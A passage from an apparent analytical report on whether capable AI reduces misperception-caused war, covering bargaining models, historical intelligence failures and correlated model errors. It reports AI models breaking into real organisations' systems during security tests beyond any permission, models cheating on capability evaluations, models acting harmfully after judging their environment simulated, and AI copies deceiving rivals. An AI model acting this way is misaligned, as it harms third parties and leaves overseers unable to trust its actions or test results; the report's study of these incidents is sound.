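A rational agent can still estimate the probability, and must do so if it has to make a choice. But a second agent may reach a different estimate, and no record shows which is closer to the truth. As in Goldstein's example, this disagreement can cause a war, even though uncertainty alone need not.

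The political scientist Erik Gartzke goes further in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing that a war must come from something that at least one side did not know. When they bargain, the two sides already account for anything both can observe. If both can see that one has bought more tanks, for example, the other concedes more and peace holds. Outside observers usually don't have the missing information either, and Gartzke compares explaining why a particular crisis ended in war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. More capable systems would observe more, which should leave fewer such unknowns, but Gartzke leaves open how much uncertainty it takes to cause a war.

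### Whether equal information produces equal estimates

Fearon claimed that rational sides with identical information reach identical estimates. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner disputed this in a 2000 article, arguing that equally well-informed experts still disagree about who will win a complex contest. Two football analysts may watch every match of a season, read the same injury reports and predict different champions. If governments are like this, they can disagree about who would win a war even if neither has a secret.

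In 2004 the political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam built a model of war on a similar idea. Two nations bargain without a common prior, so they start with different beliefs about which of them would win if they fought to the end. This difference is one of the basic causes of war in the model (Smith and Stam 2006). Fey and Ramsay objected that dropping the common prior was an unnecessary break with convention, but Smith and Stam disagreed in their 2006 reply.

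If a model allows the two sides to start with different beliefs, a modeler can explain almost any war by choosing those beliefs to fit, which is one reason to be wary of such models. But it is hard to see what would guarantee that both sides start with the same beliefs about a kind of war that has never happened.

Fearon thinks disagreements over the same facts come from limits on the ability to reason. If so, they should shrink as AI systems become more capable. But even two perfect reasoners could disagree if they started with different beliefs and lacked evidence.

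### Twenty trials

The following example shows how much evidence two perfect reasoners might need. A and B dispute 100 units, and war would use up 10 units of each side's resources. A's initial belief about its own chance of winning is the distribution Beta(8,2), which is roughly what someone would believe after seeing A win eight contests and lose two. It puts A's chance at 80 percent. B's initial belief is Beta(2,8), which puts A's chance at 20 percent.

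Both sides then watch n trials, meaning events similar enough to the war to count as evidence about it. If A wins k of them, the rules of probability give:

A's estimate of its chance = (8 + k) / (10 + n)

B's estimate of A's chance = (2 + k) / (10 + n)

The gap between them is 6/(10 + n), whatever the value of k. A will demand at least its own estimate minus the cost of war, and B will concede at most its estimate plus the cost. They can therefore make a deal only once the gap is no more than 0.2, which takes 20 trials. If A wins half of the trials, the numbers are:

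| Trials | A's estimate | B's estimate | Least A will accept | Most B will concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 70 | 30 |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 55 | 45 |
| 20 | 60% | 40% | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 55% | 45% | 45 | 55 |

Both sides update their beliefs correctly, so updating faster or more carefully would not help. Announcing their estimates would not help either, because B knows that A's confidence comes from A's starting belief and not from evidence that B lacks. If they fight, the war is still caused by misperception, because they would have settled if both had known A's true chance of winning.

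The number of trials needed for agreement depends on how firmly each side holds its starting belief. In the example, each belief carries the weight of 10 observations, and agreement takes 20 trials. If the initial estimates were the same but carried the weight of one observation, two trials would be enough, while a weight of 100 would require 200. Greater capability could help if it leads a system to recognise how little evidence it has about a new weapon and so hold its first estimate loosely. An overconfident system may need far more evidence than it will ever see to correct a mistaken estimate.

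The number of trials needed also depends on how much each side would lose by fighting. If each would lose 20 units, five trials are enough, and if each would lose 30, they can settle immediately.

New weapons rarely have 20 comparable trials. The only nuclear attacks in war took place in August 1945, against a country that had no nuclear weapons. No two countries have ever attacked each other with nuclear weapons.

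Fighting a war can provide the tests that were missing beforehand. In models like Smith and Stam's, each battle gives the two sides new evidence, their beliefs converge, and they may settle before either has won outright. But they get this evidence only through the fighting that better beliefs would have prevented. If the opening attack could destroy one side's forces or cities, there may be no second battle to learn from.

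### Learning from distant evidence

The best argument that greater capability helps here is that few situations are entirely new. A country may never have used its drone swarm in combat, but its engineers may have tested the radios and batteries thousands of times, and other countries' wars show how similar aircraft perform. A better reasoner can see how this evidence applies to the new case, while a weaker one might dismiss it all as irrelevant. If each distant observation were worth a tenth of a comparable trial, 200 of them would equal 20 trials, enough to close the gap in the example.

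Recent AI systems have improved at learning in unfamiliar settings. The ARC-AGI-3 test places a system in new puzzle environments and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the test's standard software and 99.9 percent with software better suited to the model. With the better-suited software, it needed about half as many actions per level as human players.

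This is good evidence that novelty alone does not defeat capable systems. But the test's organisers caution that its puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. A player can also get new evidence by trying an action, seeing what happens and trying another, which is harder for a government deciding whether to start a war.

Running a simulation many times does not resolve uncertainty about a value its programmers had to assume. Suppose that A would win a war if B's defences failed to recognise A's new weapon, and lose if they recognised it. A simulator can run the war a million times, but its programmers must first decide how often the defences would recognise the weapon, which is the unknown that decides the war.

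Even a poor simulator could prevent a war if both sides accepted its result as binding, but each side would want assumptions that favour itself. If they start with different beliefs about the defences, they will probably disagree about how the simulator should model them.

### Experience that goes out of date

AI progress may create new situations faster than rivals gain experience of them. Suppose each new generation of AI systems halves the value of all earlier trials, because weapons and tactics have changed, while the sides' starting beliefs keep their full weight. If A and B observe 10 comparable trials per generation, their evidence builds towards 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 trials, which is about enough for a deal. If new generations arrive twice as often, A and B observe only five trials per generation. Their evidence then never exceeds the equivalent of 10 trials, so the gap never falls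 below 0.3 and they never reach a deal.

There is some evidence that new generations of AI models are arriving faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Three models that Anthropic had not released finished training between July and October, so a rival that studied only the public models would have been studying old ones.

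Capable systems may also produce evidence faster, for example by designing cheaper tests. The net effect depends on whether the number of informative trials per generation rises or falls. Computers can speed up tests of software, but tests of how two armies or two governments respond to a new weapon still run at human speed, and rivals seldom let each other observe them.

### What a demonstration costs

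A side with a new weapon could test it in front of its rival. But like other proofs of strength, a demonstration may let the rival prepare, and Fearon notes that it can also make a first strike less likely to succeed.

Suppose A's secret weapon gives it an 80 percent chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is 50 percent. War would again cost each side 10 of the 100 units. A wants at least 70 and B will concede at most 60, so they fight. If A demonstrates the weapon, B is convinced and starts work on a countermeasure. Suppose also that whenever a deal is possible, the two sides settle on the middle of the bargaining range, which gives A a share equal to its chance of winning.

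| A's chance after B prepares | A's share if it demonstrates | What A expects from secrecy and war | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 70 | Demonstrate |
| 70% | 70 | 70 | Either |
| 65% | 65 | 70 | Keep the secret and fight |

A state will demonstrate a secret weapon only if it would lose less by doing so than by going to war. Capabilities that lose most of their value once a rival knows about them, as many cyberweapons do, are therefore the most likely to stay hidden until someone uses them.

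One demonstration may not be enough, either. B might suspect that A chose its most successful test, or that the weapon would work less well against an enemy who fought back. If B needed 20 demonstrations, and each reduced A's chance of winning by one percentage point, A would lose twice as much by persuading B as by fighting.

A could instead show a related ability that it doesn't mind revealing, for example by sharing its AI system's score on a public test. That would give B less to exploit, but B would also learn much less about how a war would go. Conditional disclosure could stop B from exploiting what its inspectors saw. But the inspectors could only report what the weapon was and how it had done in tests, and even A might not know how the weapon would perform in a war.

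### Developers' knowledge of their own systems

When the owner of an AI system does not know what the system can do, the owner has no private information about this to disclose, so both sides would remain uncertain even with complete honesty.

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

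Results near this limit were already doubtful. METR often has only a rough estimate of how long a task takes a person. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. A measured horizon of 16 hours might therefore be anywhere from about 6 to 16 hours.

Capable models can also be harder to measure because they may cheat on tests. In June, METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The test result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Testing time can also be short. For its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten working days of access for capability testing and used five tasks.

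The 16-hour limit was temporary. In November, METR published updated results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would have more than tripled between the May notice and the November update.

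The update also shows that these abilities are uneven. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging a rival's resolve is probably more like these tasks than like programming, because nobody can check the answer automatically.

Experts have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI systems can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal records, which show that from June to October the length of tasks its systems reliably completed grew much more slowly than forecasts based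 on the chart implied. If A judged its own strength by the chart and B judged A's strength by records like these, they could disagree about the odds of a war even when assessing the same system.

Organisations can disagree even when one gives the other close access to its information. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This resembles the disagreements Kirshner described, although the two organisations did not have identical information.

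If a developer and its outside testers cannot estimate to within a factor of two how long a task an AI system can handle, a rival government will struggle to predict how that system would perform in a war. Task length is not itself a measure of military strength.

### When the test was real

A developer can also be wrong about where its system is acting. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, the model was told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew this until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs.

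Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had mostly taken the real systems to be part of the exercise. In September it published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident from January. Anthropic now said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written. The three models in the original disclosure had treated their targets differently:

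| Model | What its written reasoning said | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real, but the exercise included it | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The environment was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not | Continued |
| Internal research model | The internet was a full copy, until it recognised its mistake | Stopped |

Anthropic then reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

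False beliefs therefore explain only part of what happened. Opus 4.7 correctly believed the company existed but was wrong about its permission. Mythos 5 might have gone ahead even if its beliefs had been somewhat more accurate, so it is unclear whether misperception would have caused any conflict it started. The models also had the evidence they needed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the preceding work, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic attributes the original failure to biased reasoning, and better reasoning could correct it.

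Anthropic's own mistake shows the lack of precedent more clearly. Its pre-release tests did not reveal behaviour this serious because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test but expects other gaps remain. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that in October the company disclosed further unintended actions by its models on government websites.

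The same confusion could be far more dangerous in a military system. If A's system attacked B's network believing this was part of an exercise, B would see a real attack that A's leaders had not ordered and might not know about. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the breaches.

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. In every harmful run, the newer models first stated that their environment was simulated. They were right this time, so the test could not show what they would do if the environment were real.

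## What intelligence failures by powerful states show

Governments spent heavily on judging their rivals long before AI systems could help, and official inquiries have examined many of their mistakes in detail. An intelligence service may fail to collect the decisive evidence, misinterpret what it has, or be deceived by its opponent, and leaders may ignore a sound warning. Not every intelligence failure causes a conflict through misperception, because a country that fails to foresee an attack might have had to fight even with perfect warning.

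### Pearl Harbor, 1941

In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In one sent in September, Japan asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in each part of Pearl Harbor. By late November American leaders expected Japan to attack somewhere, most probably in South-East Asia, but the attack on Hawaii on 7 December surprised them.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor*, explained the surprise by separating signals, the clues that pointed to the real attack, from noise, the clues that pointed elsewhere. The signals were easy to pick out after the attack, but beforehand they competed with plausible evidence that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Several government agencies each held some of the signals, and bureaucracy and secrecy kept anyone from putting them together. In the book's foreword, Schelling warned of "a poverty of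 expectations", meaning that officials watch for a few familiar dangers instead of likely ones.

The main errors before Pearl Harbor were in interpreting and sharing evidence, but collection was also incomplete, since the diplomatic messages never mentioned the plan to attack Hawaii. A perfect reasoner with access to all the collected evidence would have taken the danger to Hawaii more seriously without being sure of it.

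Better warning would have saved ships and lives at Pearl Harbor, but Japan had already decided on war. The misperception that helped cause the war was probably Japan's. Its leaders knew they would struggle to win a long war and hoped that early American defeats would persuade the United States to settle.

### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that military intelligence had received many warnings and explained them away. Its analysts relied on a theory, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to cripple Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory was out of date by 1973. The forces facing Israel were larger than ever, but the analysts thought that Syria's were defensive and that Egypt's were holding an exercise.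 On 5 October they still rated war a "low probability".

The head of military intelligence had also promised that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The army relied on this promise and never made a detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts with its regular forces alone. The warning came at about 4:30 a.m. on the day of the attack, and the predicted start time was 6 p.m., four hours after the attack actually began.

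Egypt concealed its plan for the 1973 Yom Kippur War well. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that nearly all of Egypt's officers did not know about it two days before the war. But Israel also passed up evidence it could have collected. According to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, Colonel Menachem Digli asked several times a day for permission to use special listening devices in Egypt, and the head of military intelligence refused. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* describes how another officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack.

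In Israel, only one body evaluated intelligence, and its estimate was wrong, so ministers had no sound estimate to ignore. When the warning finally came, the prime minister ordered full mobilisation, a decision the commission praised.

American analysts made a similar mistake with different information. Penney (2012), in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, describes a report of 29 September that set out a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front, but a CIA bulletin on the day the war began stated that neither side seemed bent on starting one. Analysts found it hard to disagree with Israel about Israel's own security. They also doubted that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would start a war he expected to lose. They had recognised in a May estimate that he might do so to force the great powers to intervene, but they gave this correct explanation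 too little weight.

Sadat preferred diplomacy, according to one of the CIA's sources. If Israel had believed his threats, it might have offered him enough to avoid a war, or mobilised early enough to deter one.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team sent to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq's weapons capability had essentially been gone since 1991.

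In *Regime Strategic Intent*, the survey group used captured documents and interviews with captured officials to reconstruct why Saddam Hussein did not simply prove this. He believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in its war with Iran, and that fear of them had helped to keep American forces out of Baghdad in 1991. He had to show that Iraq had disarmed to escape UN sanctions, but he wanted Iran to think that Iraq might not have. Anything that convinced the inspectors would also have shown Iran that Iraq was weak.

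The survey group warned that many detainees feared prosecution and tried to shift blame. One adviser said Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers an explanation that depends less on deliberate bluffing. Because Iraq had hidden weapons earlier, each new admission made the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept them in place. The leadership also had trouble controlling its own officials, so some of the ambiguity may have been unplanned.

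Saddam misjudged the United States too. He expected its fear of casualties to prevent an invasion and thought any attack would resemble the four-day bombing campaign of 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, his ministers urged him to offer official condolences, but he refused. The survey group thought this refusal probably reflected how poorly he understood American politics.

In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), Jervis reviewed the official inquiries and argued that the American conclusion was wrong but reasonable. Iraq had built such weapons, used them, lied about them and obstructed inspectors, and no other explanation of its behaviour looked more plausible. He criticised analysts for being too certain and for not noticing how far they relied on this plausibility instead of direct evidence. He thought better analysis would have made them less confident but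 would not have reversed their conclusion.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that analysts start out 80 percent sure that Iraq has weapons, and think that an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time. Their conclusion then depends on how often they think a disarmed Iraq would do the same:

| Chance that a disarmed Iraq would obstruct inspectors | Chance that Iraq has weapons, after it obstructs them |
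|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 60% | 86% |

An analyst who understood Saddam's fear of Iran would have chosen something closer to the second row. A 2006 CIA review, published by the National Security Archive, criticised the agency's analysts for not considering how events looked to "a paranoid dictatorship". But even at 86 percent, a government already inclined towards war might have invaded.

More evidence could have helped more than better reasoning. The United States had no embassy in Iraq and few sources there, but UN inspectors returned in late 2002, and waiting would have given them time to search. If American leaders had known the truth about Iraq's weapons, they would have lost their main public argument for the war, though some also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons.

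### Ukraine, February 2022

The American warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a major success. American and British officials published intelligence about Russia's preparations, including plans to fabricate a pretext. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* describes how the head of British defence intelligence publicly contradicted Russia's claim that it was withdrawing troops. An unnamed official told The Intercept (2022) that American agencies became convinced only in February that Russia would invade, and that President Vladimir Putin may have kept his options open until late. The warning did not prevent the war, and Harrington (2022) notes that Ukraine's government dismissed it.

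The same American agencies badly misjudged how the war would go. According to The Intercept, they told the White House that Kyiv would fall within a week or two, and the CIA was already planning to support a Ukrainian insurgency. PBS's *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (2022) reports that the agencies overestimated Russia's forces and underestimated Ukraine and its president. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* describes the certainty of leading experts as no less remarkable than their error.

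French intelligence made the opposite mistake. The head of France's armed forces said afterwards that his services had expected conquest to come at a "monstrous cost" and thought that Russia had other options, according to The Washington Times (2022). Their estimate was right, but they doubted that Russia would invade. Their reasoning would have worked if Russia's leaders had made the same estimate, but Russian planners expected to seize Kyiv quickly against little resistance (Georgetown University, 2024). A state can therefore assess a war accurately and still fail to predict what a rival that misjudges it will do.

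Of the errors discussed here, Russia's is the most likely to have caused a war. If its leaders had foreseen the failure to take Kyiv and the years of losses that followed, they would have had much more reason to settle for less. American officials also expected a quick Russian victory, so they could hardly have corrected the error.

### Israel, October 2023

Israel's domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, learned as early as 2018 that Hamas had a plan to invade from Gaza, but did not consider it a realistic threat, according to Michigan Public (2025). A sergeant in the signals intelligence unit warned senior officers in an e-mail, quoted by IDA, that Hamas was practising the operation and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023 and overran the Israeli division guarding the border.

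i24NEWS's *IDF review panel systemic and long-standing failures caused Oct 7 catastrophe* reports that a military review panel found that Hamas's October 7 attack "did not emerge from an information vacuum" and that intelligence from the night before could have led to a clear warning. Testimony described in Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* suggests that some senior officers who reviewed Hamas's attack plan did not know that its core dated from 2018. If they had known how long Hamas had been developing it, they might have asked for more troops on the border.

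According to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians, first report on 7 October attack*, two other causes were that officers knew less than before about Hamas's culture, religion and language, and that a wish to protect valuable sources helped keep the alert level low. The Center for Israel Education (2025) reports that an earlier military probe found too much reliance on technological surveillance. It also notes that three of that probe's findings, including missed warning signs, repeated those of the Agranat Commission. These failures recurred despite half a century of better technology.

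Even officers who recognised the threat did not always plan for it. A senior official told Ynet that the General Staff had defined Hamas as a "terror army" years earlier, but that the military kept planning for a much weaker enemy. Accurate beliefs would probably have let Israel stop or limit the attack, but they would not have ended its conflict with Hamas.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

An intelligence service can miss fewer attacks by warning more readily, but it will then raise more false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 suspicious troop build-ups lead to an attack. A country loses 1 unit each time it mobilises, and it loses either 20 or 100 units more in a surprise attack than in one it is ready for.

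| Policy | Attacks caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Total cost if surprise costs 20 | Total cost if surprise costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn rarely | 10 | 20 | 33% | 230 | 1,030 |
| Warn sometimes | 16 | 98 | 14% | 194 | 514 |
| Warn often | 19 | 294 | 6% | 333 | 413 |
| Better analysts | 19 | 20 | 49% | 59 | 139 |

The first three policies use equally skilled analysts and differ only in how much evidence the analysts require before warning. Of these, warning sometimes produces the lowest loss if a surprise counts as a loss of 20, and warning often produces the lowest if it counts as 100. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats Pearl Harbor as a choice of this kind, in which an analyst must decide whether to alert a leader or wait for more evidence.

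Better analysts cut the total cost by about two-thirds in either case, compared with the cheapest of these policies. But about half of their alarms are still false, because real attacks are so rare. Leaders who mobilise for nothing several times may start ignoring the alarms. An opponent can encourage this by making repeated threats, and Sadat had threatened war many times in the two years before 1973. Some alarms that look false may have been correct, if the attacker saw the mobilisation and cancelled its plans.

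Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the major ones came mainly from leaders' psychology and less from analysts missing relevant data, since leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He also thought most proposed remedies were impractical or created new problems. Planning for the worst case, for example, produces constant alarms, and appointing someone to argue against every estimate may lead everyone else to ignore that person.

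His emphasis on leaders fits Saddam's misreading of the United States better than it fits Israel in 1973, when ministers acted on the estimate they received. His argument that some failures are inevitable is stronger, but it does not imply that their number is fixed, as the last row of the table shows.

The famous cases also do not show how often intelligence services fail. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that the public probably associates warning with failures such as Pearl Harbor. Nobody holds an inquiry when two governments judge each other correctly and settle, and serious misjudgments that do not lead to war also attract little attention. Inquiries are also subject to hindsight, as the American review of the 1973 failure acknowledged: "what may seem so clear now did not, could not, seem so clear then."

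### What a better reasoner would have changed

These services' failures are better evidence about the effects of collecting more information than about the effects of reasoning much better. The services had far more money and technology than most of their opponents, so their failures seem to support the view that error persists as capability rises. But they spent the money mostly on more evidence and more analysts, who still had human minds.

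| Error | Would a better reasoner with the same evidence have avoided it? |
|---|---|
| Not expecting an attack on Pearl Harbor | Perhaps, if it could see every agency's evidence |
| Taking Egypt's preparations in 1973 for an exercise | Probably |
| Near-certainty that Iraq had weapons | Yes |
| Thinking that Iraq probably had weapons | Probably not |
| Confidence that Kyiv would fall within days | Yes, though it might still have thought this likely |
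| Dismissing Hamas's plan as unrealistic | Probably, especially once Hamas was practising it |

An AI analyst would have other advantages over a human one. It could read every agency's reports in a morning, it would not tire during a night shift, and it would have no career to protect. A leader could also question it directly, so a warning like the sergeant's would not have to pass through several layers of officers.

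But people would still decide what information the AI system received. Agencies that hide sources from each other might also hide them from a shared system, or they might build separate systems and continue their rivalry through those. A commander could still refuse to switch on a listening device. Even an AI system without ambition could learn to avoid unwelcome conclusions, because training it on officials' ratings of its reports might have much the same effect as reprimanding an officer for predicting war.

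Leaders could also ignore an AI system's estimate. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) points out that even a perfect estimate is useless without a receptive reader. Jervis argues in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* that presidents usually want confidence in one policy, not an analyst's doubts. A well-calibrated system would often have to express doubt, and a leader who disliked its answer could ask another system. A long public record of accurate forecasts might make a system harder to dismiss, but only on questions similar to those in the record.

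Letting the AI system make the decision would prevent leaders from ignoring a sound warning, but also from correcting a bad estimate or deciding that the evidence does not justify a war.

Greater AI capability may help least in the governments that most need it. Saddam Hussein discouraged even loyal dissent, and his deputies feared him. An AI adviser in such a government would receive reports from officials afraid to send bad news, and the officials who ran it would have the same reason to hide any assessment that cast doubt on a war their leader wanted.

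## Similar systems, alien systems and shared mistakes

Both sides in a dispute might consult AI systems from the same developer, or from different developers that used much the same training text. These systems might understand each other better than the leaders of two different countries do. They might also make the same mistakes, and some shared mistakes are much more dangerous than others.

### Asking what one would do oneself

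People often misjudge a rival by assuming that it thinks as they do. For an AI system facing an exact copy of itself, that assumption is largely true. To predict whether its copy B would accept an offer of 40 units, system A can work out what it would decide in B's position. Unlike cooperation by proof, this doesn't require A to read B's code.

But A also needs to know what B knows. In the earlier example where only B knew whether war would cost it 5 or 30 units, being a copy of B wouldn't tell A which was true. A would still demand 90, and war would still follow half the time.

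### Games against copies and other models

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compares play against copies with play against other models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, models with at least 32 billion parameters always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other, so their partner didn't have to be identical. But when one of them played a model with 8 billion parameters, the small model defected and the large one defected in response, so the large model had not misread its opponent.

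The same models played a game in which two players want to meet, but one prefers the opera and the other a football match. In one version, 11 of the 12 pairings of different models mostly or always chose the opera. This favoured whichever model was the first player, and the other model went along despite having the information that meeting at the football match would give it a higher payoff. A shared habit like this could prevent fights between AI systems that prefer peace but favour different deals. A real dispute has no designated first player, though, and each side would prefer to be treated as the first player.

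Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, against copies of themselves, other models and simple fixed strategies. When two different models had to divide a prize, their average demands were mostly between 32 and 51 percent of it, so two typical demands added up to no more than the whole prize, or only slightly more. But an even split is a less obvious answer when one side is stronger than it is in a simple game.

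The models performed similarly in games of coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. The developer's identity predicted a model's cooperation rate better than the model's size or reasoning ability did. If the same holds in disputes, capable systems might come to reason alike but still differ in their willingness to fight.

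Accurate prediction also does not guarantee cooperation. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time, so two copies could predict each other almost perfectly and still do badly. A sample prompt from the experiment describes the opponent only as "another player", which does not indicate whether the opponent is a copy of the model.

### When a copy guesses wrong

Two copies of the same AI system can behave differently if people give them different instructions. Suppose copies A and B are negotiating over how to divide 100 units. A would accept 40 if it were in B's position, so it offers B 40. But B's government has told B to go to war if it is offered less than 45. If A expects only 50 from war, both sides would have preferred a deal that gave B between 45 and 50, but A's offer leads to war. A could avoid this by considering what it would do under B's instructions, but B has a reason to keep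 those instructions secret or exaggerate them.

Copies also diverge as they gain different memories. The Mythos 5 incident showed that a copy that has not done the preceding work may judge the same evidence differently. A fresh copy might therefore be poor at predicting the judgments of one that has spent weeks managing a crisis.

If the copies work for rival principals (the people or organisations they act for), each may have a reason to deceive the other. A copy could also work out which lies it would believe and tell those to the other.

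A might not even be dealing with the version it knows. Affonso found large changes between generations of models with similar names:

| Product line | Oldest version's cooperation rate | Middle version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models (GPT-4o, 4.1, 5) | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models (Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3% | 28.5% | 56.8% |

Someone who expected the newest version to behave like the oldest would have been badly wrong about both product lines, in opposite directions.

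### Counterparts of an unfamiliar design

Experience with one kind of system can give A unwarranted confidence about another kind. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. A player scored 3 points when both cooperated and none when it cooperated with a defector. At these rates, a partner that cooperated in the last round would average about 1.7 points against Opus 4.6 and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

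In a dispute, the same mistake could start a war. In the example with B's two possible costs, suppose 95 percent of the systems A has dealt with had the high cost and accepted a demand of 90. Demanding 90 gives A an average of 88, compared with 65 from the safe demand. But if only 20 percent of systems with an unfamiliar design would accept it, the average falls to 58 and war follows four times in five. This could happen even if A's forecasts had been perfectly calibrated for every system it had met before. Goldstein's point that people and machines have different strengths and weaknesses would then also apply to two machines.

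A more capable system might notice sooner that its experience doesn't apply. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had language models play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against 240 strategies. When an opponent switched strategy mid-game, the models detected the change and responded within a few rounds. That is encouraging, but the strategies were well known and mostly simple, and in a war there may not be time to learn over a few rounds.

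### How often models make the same mistakes

The most direct evidence of correlated error comes from asking many models the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
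|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so some agreement beyond random guessing is expected. But agreement was also higher for pairs from the same company, and for more accurate pairs even when they came from different companies. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 percentage points more often when both are wrong. Sharing a developer adds only about 2 points. On HuggingFace the effects are closer, at about 5 points for accuracy and 7 for a shared developer.

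They also compared 20 models' ratings of 1,800 job-résumé pairs, treating human ratings as correct. The more accurate models again had more strongly correlated errors.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of models while allowing for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because both are right. For example, two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions if their errors were independent. If they instead matched on 91 percent, their score would be 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' stated probabilities.

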